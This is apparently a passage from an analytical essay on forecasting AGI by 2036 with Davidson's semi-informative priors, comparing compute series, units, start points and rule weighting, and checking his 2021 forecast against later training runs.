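*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* provides a different kind of check, based on model design instead of past trends. It projects that the 2028 model will use a smaller fraction of its network on each piece of text than the 2026 model, which should double the effective compute it gets from the same physical compute. Part of that gain might be lost because the 2028 model would be short of training data. Physical compute would rise 15× and effective compute perhaps 20× to 30×, so software would contribute a factor of 1.3 to 2 over two years, compared with 9 at a rate of 3× a year. The estimate is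 a lower bound rather than a central figure because it covers only one improvement to pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning and better data.

### Why the three series nearly agree

For physical compute counted from 10²¹ FLOP, research compute gives 7.3% and 12%, while the largest run gives 6.5% and 13%. Similar results are expected because F and D are ratios, so a constant multiple cancels.

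The scale of a series does have a small effect, because the start point is fixed at 10²¹ FLOP. Research compute is about 60 times the largest run, so it passed that point earlier, which adds 1.8 OOMs of failure to F. In the median forecast for the largest run, where D is 3.1, the extra failure would lower the chance of AGI from 10.7% to 10.0%.

The series diverge only where the ratios between them change. In the fast forecast, the largest run grows by 4.0 OOMs and world AI capacity by only 2.9, because the leading developers take a rising share of the world's chips and concentrate more of them in one run. In the slow forecast, the two grow by almost the same amount.

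Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and that outside forecasts put the figure at 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If the 2027 figure is 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power roughly doubles in a year, and its computing capacity perhaps triples once better chips are included. The world's stock of AI chips is on course to grow about 2.6× over the same year. At those rates, OpenAI would gain only about 0.06 orders of magnitude a year on the world, so the choice of series would make little difference for several years.

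World capacity has the lowest probabilities in the main table, but most of the difference comes from its value of M. With the same M of 20 as the other two series, its probabilities would be 6.3% in the slow forecast and 10% in the fast one.

The three compute series are not independent, so this agreement should not count as confirmation. The same chip prices and wave of investment drive all of them, and here the forecaster has also given two of them the same prior. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that several independent trends can increase confidence when they converge.

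### Which choices matter most

We can compare the choices by changing one at a time and keeping the others at a baseline. The baseline uses the largest run, measured in physical compute and counted from 10²¹ FLOP, with M = 20 and the median forecast of 3.1 OOMs. It gives a chance of 10.7%.

| Choice | Options | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Physical; software at 3×; software at 10× | 11%; 20%; 27% | 2.5 |
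| M | 20; 28; 59 | 11%; 8.4%; 4.6% | 2.3 |
| Growth forecast | Slow; median; fast | 6.5%; 11%; 13% | 2.1 |
| Start point | 10²¹ FLOP; $1 of compute in 1956 | 11%; 5.2% | 2.0 |
| Series | Largest run; research compute; world capacity | 11%; 11%; 8.3% | 1.3 |

The choice of unit ranks first and the choice of series last, and the three in between are too close for their order to mean much. The ranking also depends on which options a forecaster takes seriously. If software follows research compute, the effective figure is 17% and the ratio for the unit falls to 1.6, below the ratio for the start point. If a forecaster rules out an M as high as 59 because it implies an absurdly large median requirement, the ratio for M falls to 1.3. If a forecaster let the 5× trend run to 2036, the growth forecast would rank first, at 3.3. The series stays near the bottom in all these cases.

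The start point matters more here than it did for calendar years, because 64 years were few compared with an M of 299, while the 21.2 OOMs of compute since 1956 are about three-quarters of an M of 28. Moving the start from 10²¹ FLOP back to 1956 adds 15.2 OOMs to F. If the forecaster keeps the median requirement at 10⁴¹ FLOP, M also rises by 15.2. If M stays at 20 instead, the chance is 7.0% and the ratio is 1.5.

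Using M also assumes a particular shape for the distribution. The log-uniform model, which has no M, gives probabilities of 9.5% in the slow forecast, 16% in the median and 21% in the fast one, each about one and a half times the baseline formula's result.

Every row so far has assumed one virtual success, the setting that controls how strongly failures lower the estimate. With half a virtual success and the same first-trial probability, the formula becomes:

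**P = 1 − √[(M/2 + F)/(M/2 + F + D)]**

The baseline falls from 10.7% to 8.5%. With a 1956 start and an M of 28, the chance falls from 5.9% to 4.1%, a proportionally larger drop because there is more past failure to update on. When Davidson made the same change, his high estimate for compute fell from 22% to 13%. This formula gives 12.5% for the same inputs. Davidson thought such comparisons overstate the effect, since a forecaster who lowers the number of virtual successes should also raise the first-trial probability somewhat.

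A forecaster who switches to effective compute at 3× a year and also adopts the fast forecast gets 22%. Multiplying the separate effects, 1.9 for the unit and 1.25 for the forecast, would give 25%. The combined figure is lower because D appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, so each additional OOM raises the probability by less than the one before.

### What the probabilities assume about today's AI

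All of these numbers are priors. The only information they use about what AI research has achieved is that it has not yet produced AGI, which some people dispute as of late 2026. The formula doesn't apply for anyone who thinks AGI has arrived, because it assumes an unbroken run of failures.

Davidson's definition sets a high bar because it covers virtually any cognitive task, and there is some direct evidence that current systems fall short. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Work at one research institute is a small sample of cognitive tasks, but a system that fails at it does not meet the definition.

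The formula can't help settle a dispute over the definition of AGI. Epoch AI's explainer on Davidson's method lists insensitivity to small changes in that definition as one of the method's weaknesses. A forecaster would probably pick the same M whether AGI had to match humans at 90% or 99% of cognitive tasks, because neither the comparisons with past technologies nor the biological anchors are precise enough to separate the two. Given current AI capabilities, the two milestones could be years apart, and one of them could already have been reached.

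The explainer also notes that the method suits a forecaster who doesn't know what fraction of the way to the goal research has come. Most people were in that position in 1956, and arguably in 2020, but that is harder to defend now. Epoch AI's capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. None of this enters M, F or D unless a forecaster counts software progress, and then it enters only as a rate.

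To illustrate how far such evidence could move the estimates, suppose that what we have seen of AI by late 2026 is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. A prior of 6.5% then becomes 17%, and a prior of 13% becomes 31%. If the evidence is ten times as likely, the same priors become 41% and 60%. The ratio between the two estimates shrinks as the evidence gets stronger, so a forecaster who is confident about the evidence can worry less about the growth forecast. A forecaster who thinks that capabilities are a poor guide to the remaining distance has to rely on the prior, and for that person the choice of unit matters more than the choice of series.

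## Weighing several series and testing the choice

A series, a unit, a start point and an M together make a rule for turning effort into a probability. A forecaster who finds several rules plausible can give each a weight and average the resulting probabilities. Each year without AGI is evidence against the rules that made AGI likely by then, so those rules should lose weight.

### Updating the weights

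Davidson explains the reason with the example of a button. A coin toss has decided whether each press has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound, so the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. Someone presses the button and hears nothing. Silence had a 20% chance on the 80% setting and a 99% chance on the 1% setting, so the probability of the 80% setting falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

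Keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictory beliefs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button is dead and a 50% chance that it pops on half of all presses. The chance that it never makes a sound is at least 50%. But with fixed weights, every press has a 25% chance of a pop, so the chance of three silent presses is only 0.75³, or 42%.

With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI so far under a rule is M/(M + F). The forecaster multiplies each rule's starting weight by this number, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. For the largest training run in 2020, the three compute rules give:

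- M from researcher-years, with X = 5: 28/(28 + 17.7) = 0.61
- Lifetime anchor: 18.2/(18.2 + 17.7) = 0.51
- Evolutionary anchor: 20/(20 + 2.5) = 0.89

The starting weight must not reflect the failure to reach AGI so far. A forecaster who lowers the lifetime anchor's starting weight because it made AGI likely by 2020, and then multiplies that weight by 0.51, penalises it twice for the same failure.

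### Davidson's combined estimate

Davidson saw one reason to give compute rules less weight, that the reasoning behind them is more speculative, and one reason to give them more, that they use more information about what went into AI research. He judged the two reasons about equally strong, so calendar years, researcher-years and compute each start with 30% of the weight. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that AGI can never be built, or is so hard that a century of work would have almost no chance of producing it.

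For the compute rules he assumed that the largest run of 2036 would cost $1 billion, which makes D 4.3 OOMs. The working formula gives these figures:

| Rule | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 0.82 | 32.6% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 0.65 | 25.9% | 8.0% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 5% | 0.61 | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 0.51 | 6.7% | 11% |
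| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 0.89 | 17.6% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 1.00 | 13.2% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 7.4%. Davidson reports 7.3% in one place and 7.5% in another, and rounds to 8%.

The evolutionary anchor has less than a fifth of the weight but contributes almost two-fifths of the 7.4%. The answer would be 8.6% if the whole compute share went to that anchor and 5.8% if it went to the X = 5 rule. Halving the number of virtual successes lowered Davidson's figure from 7.3% to 6.6%.

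Updating the weights made little difference here, since fixed weights would have given 7.6%. Updating matters more when some rules implied that AGI would very likely have arrived by now. For calendar years, Davidson tried equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Fixed weights gave a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036, and updated weights gave 5.4%, because updating cut the weight on the 1/10 rule from a third to 7%.

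Under a very optimistic compute rule, the failure to build AGI so far can become substantial evidence that AGI is impossible. Davidson paired the X = 1 rule, which has an M of only about 5.5, with a 20% starting weight on impossibility, and by 2020 that weight had risen to 50%. A shift that large from a few decades of failure is a good reason to avoid such a small M.

His low estimate was 1%, for which he gave compute no weight, raised the probability that AGI is impossible to 20% and used a first-trial probability of 1/1000. His high estimate was 18%, for which he gave compute 40% of the weight, used a first-trial probability of 1/100 and assumed a $100 billion training run. He regarded both as extreme because each combines several assumptions that push the result in the same direction.

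Carrying the same starting weights forward to December 2026 gives calendar years 34% of the weight, researcher-years 26%, the three compute rules 26% together, and impossibility 14%. With the median forecast of 3.1 OOMs for the largest run, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.6%. The slow forecast gives 3.6% and the fast one 5.2%. Switching the evolutionary anchor to effective compute, with software progress of 3× a year, raises the 4.6% to 5.9%. The choice of unit therefore matters much less when the rules are averaged than when a single compute rule is used.

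### One wave of growth counted three times

The same investment drives growth in all three compute series. They are also nested, because a final training run is part of total research compute, and research uses part of the world's chips.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to five rules: calendar years, researcher-years, the largest run, research compute and world capacity. If the three compute rules all start late and use an M of 20, the median forecasts give a 7.4% chance of AGI by 2036. If the compute rules instead share one third of the weight, the chance falls to 5.8%. The 1.6-point difference comes only from counting compute three times.

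A worse mistake is to treat the series as independent routes to AGI. Separately, the series give chances of about 11%, 11% and 8%. Multiplying the three chances of failure and subtracting the result from 1 gives a combined chance of 27%, which counts each new data centre as three separate attempts. A forecaster can avoid both errors by fixing one weight for compute as a whole and dividing it among the series, as Davidson divided his 30% among three ways of setting M.

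Averaging also assumes that only one rule is right, when people and compute probably both drive progress. Davidson suggested that future work could define a trial as a 1% rise in the product of labour and compute, each raised to a power. He did not work this out, but a rough estimate is possible with X = 5, which counts five doublings of compute as one doubling of researcher-years. In those units, researcher-years have contributed about 10.5 doublings since 1956 and compute the equivalent of 14. By 2036 they add another 1.5 and 2.1. With an M of 18.5 doublings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.6%, compared with 5% for researcher-years alone and 6% for compute alone.

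The 7.6% is probably too high. Davidson's M of 18.5 describes a typical research field, whose tools also improve over three centuries, so a series that counts better tools as extra effort needs a larger M.

### How the 2021 forecast has done

Davidson's cautious forecast allowed 3.3 OOMs of growth in the largest training run between 2020 and 2036. Grok 4 had accounted for about 3.2 of these by July 2025, five years into the sixteen-year period, and GPT-6 Astra brought the total to 3.5. His central assumption of 4.3 OOMs may be exceeded by 2028, since *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run that year about three times larger than it allows.

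Spending accounts for most of the error. If GPT-6 Astra's chips ran for 100 days at $2 per H100-hour, the run cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4 OOMs more than GPT-3. The cautious forecast included only 1.3 OOMs of spending growth by 2036. The other 1.1 OOMs of growth in compute since GPT-3 came from cheaper compute, which is a little over half of the 2 OOMs Davidson expected from that source by 2036.

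He had good grounds to expect faster growth. Spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018, and in 2020 it was only about one and a half orders of magnitude short of his $100 million figure. At the earlier pace, it would have reached that figure in about three years. He called the figure conservative for this reason, but still gave it about half the weight.

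Other forecasters also set costs too low. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the forecasts of training costs that experts and experienced forecasters made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, had already exceeded their forecast for 2024. According to the post, Cotra's higher forecast, made three years before theirs, was likely to prove more accurate.

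Forecasts of spending can be accurate. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra's model and a later one that Davidson published in 2023 both came close on spending and the price of compute but underestimated algorithmic progress. That error doesn't affect forecasters who count physical compute, but it matters most to those who count effective compute.

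Forecasting a series also brings in evidence about AI capability, which the method is meant to leave out. Davidson noted that a $100 billion run was plausible only if earlier investment had produced promising systems. Developers spent more because their models worked, so growth in spending is evidence of capability even without other information about AI. A forecaster who later updates on today's AI systems should allow for this to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

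Adding the 3.5 OOMs since 2020 to the median forecast for the next ten years gives 6.6 OOMs, slightly more than Davidson's aggressive figure of 6.3. If he had known this, the evolutionary anchor would have given a 23% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of the 13% in his cautious case.

However, the absence of AGI barely counts against that rule. In 2020 the evolutionary anchor implied an 87% chance that the next 3.5 OOMs would pass without AGI, and the calendar-year rule implied 98% for the same six years. The ratio is 0.88, so the absence of AGI since 2020 has reduced the evolutionary anchor's weight relative to calendar years by only about an eighth. Halving that relative weight would take more than 20 further OOMs without AGI.

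AGI arriving within ten years would be far more informative than its not arriving. It would shift the odds about fourfold towards the evolutionary anchor, because the probability of arrival in that time is 11% under that anchor and 2.6% under the calendar-year rule. Until AGI arrives, events can test the forecast of the series but can hardly test the prior.

Davidson proposed a different test but did not carry it out. It involves listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether the predicted share arrived on time. This would test his way of choosing first-trial probabilities better than waiting for AGI can.

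### Signs of a bad choice

One sign that a compute series measures effort poorly is that it stalls while capability climbs. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, puts GPT-4.5 at 137 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute. Grok 4, which held the training compute record, scored 147. One flat year is weak evidence, because records come in steps, but three are a stronger warning. If game-playing programs count, the record stayed flat between 2017 and 2020 while language models improved enormously.

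Before changing anything, the forecaster should check that the stall is real. Epoch AI labels several of its compute estimates speculative, including the one for Claude Opus 4, which it inferred partly from the likely size of an earlier model. If the stall is real, the forecaster should either switch to total research compute or add software progress, but not both. Either change uses evidence about capability to choose the prior, so the forecaster should later give that evidence less weight.

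A result that depends on the start point is another sign. Moving the start from 10²¹ FLOP back to 1956 lowers the baseline chance of AGI by 2036 from 10.7% to 5.2%. The obvious fix is to use both start points, which gives 8.2% after the update if they begin with equal weights.

This repair can mislead, because a late start gains weight by ignoring failures. For the same median requirement, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 0.89 with the late start and 0.67 with the early one. The gain is fair only if the forecaster has a reason for the late start that does not come from the failures themselves. Davidson's reason, the amount of computation a brain does, meets that condition, but the observation that nothing worked before 2018 does not.

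The unit can also change partway through a series. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by their speed, their memory and the links between chips. On this index, capacity grew 4.6× in a year instead of 2.6×, so a forecaster who switched to it for that year would add 0.25 OOMs, or 57 trials, from a kind of growth not counted in earlier years. If the gap lasted ten years, it would raise the median D for world capacity from 2.3 to about 4.8.

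The remedy is to recalculate the whole series in the new unit, back to the start point, and reset M to match. If this isn't possible with the old records, keeping the old unit is better. Scaling the two units to agree in one year removes the jump between them but not the difference in growth. Measures of capability need the same care. Epoch AI also changed the method behind its Capabilities Index that month, so old and new scores may not be comparable.

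Finally, a forecast may need more computation than the world will have. Extending the largest run's trend of 5× a year for ten years requires 7.0 OOMs of growth. If chip spending rises 20% a year, the run could grow by only about 5.0 OOMs, even using all the world's AI chips. Capping D at that limit lowers the chance of AGI from 21% to 16%. The cap doesn't account for whether anyone would pay for such a run.

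Electricity is another limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that those chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. At that efficiency, the median forecast for world capacity would require about 7,000 gigawatts by 2036, around twice the output of all the world's power stations today. The forecast therefore depends on chips becoming far more efficient, and a forecaster who doubts they will improve that much should lower D for all three series.
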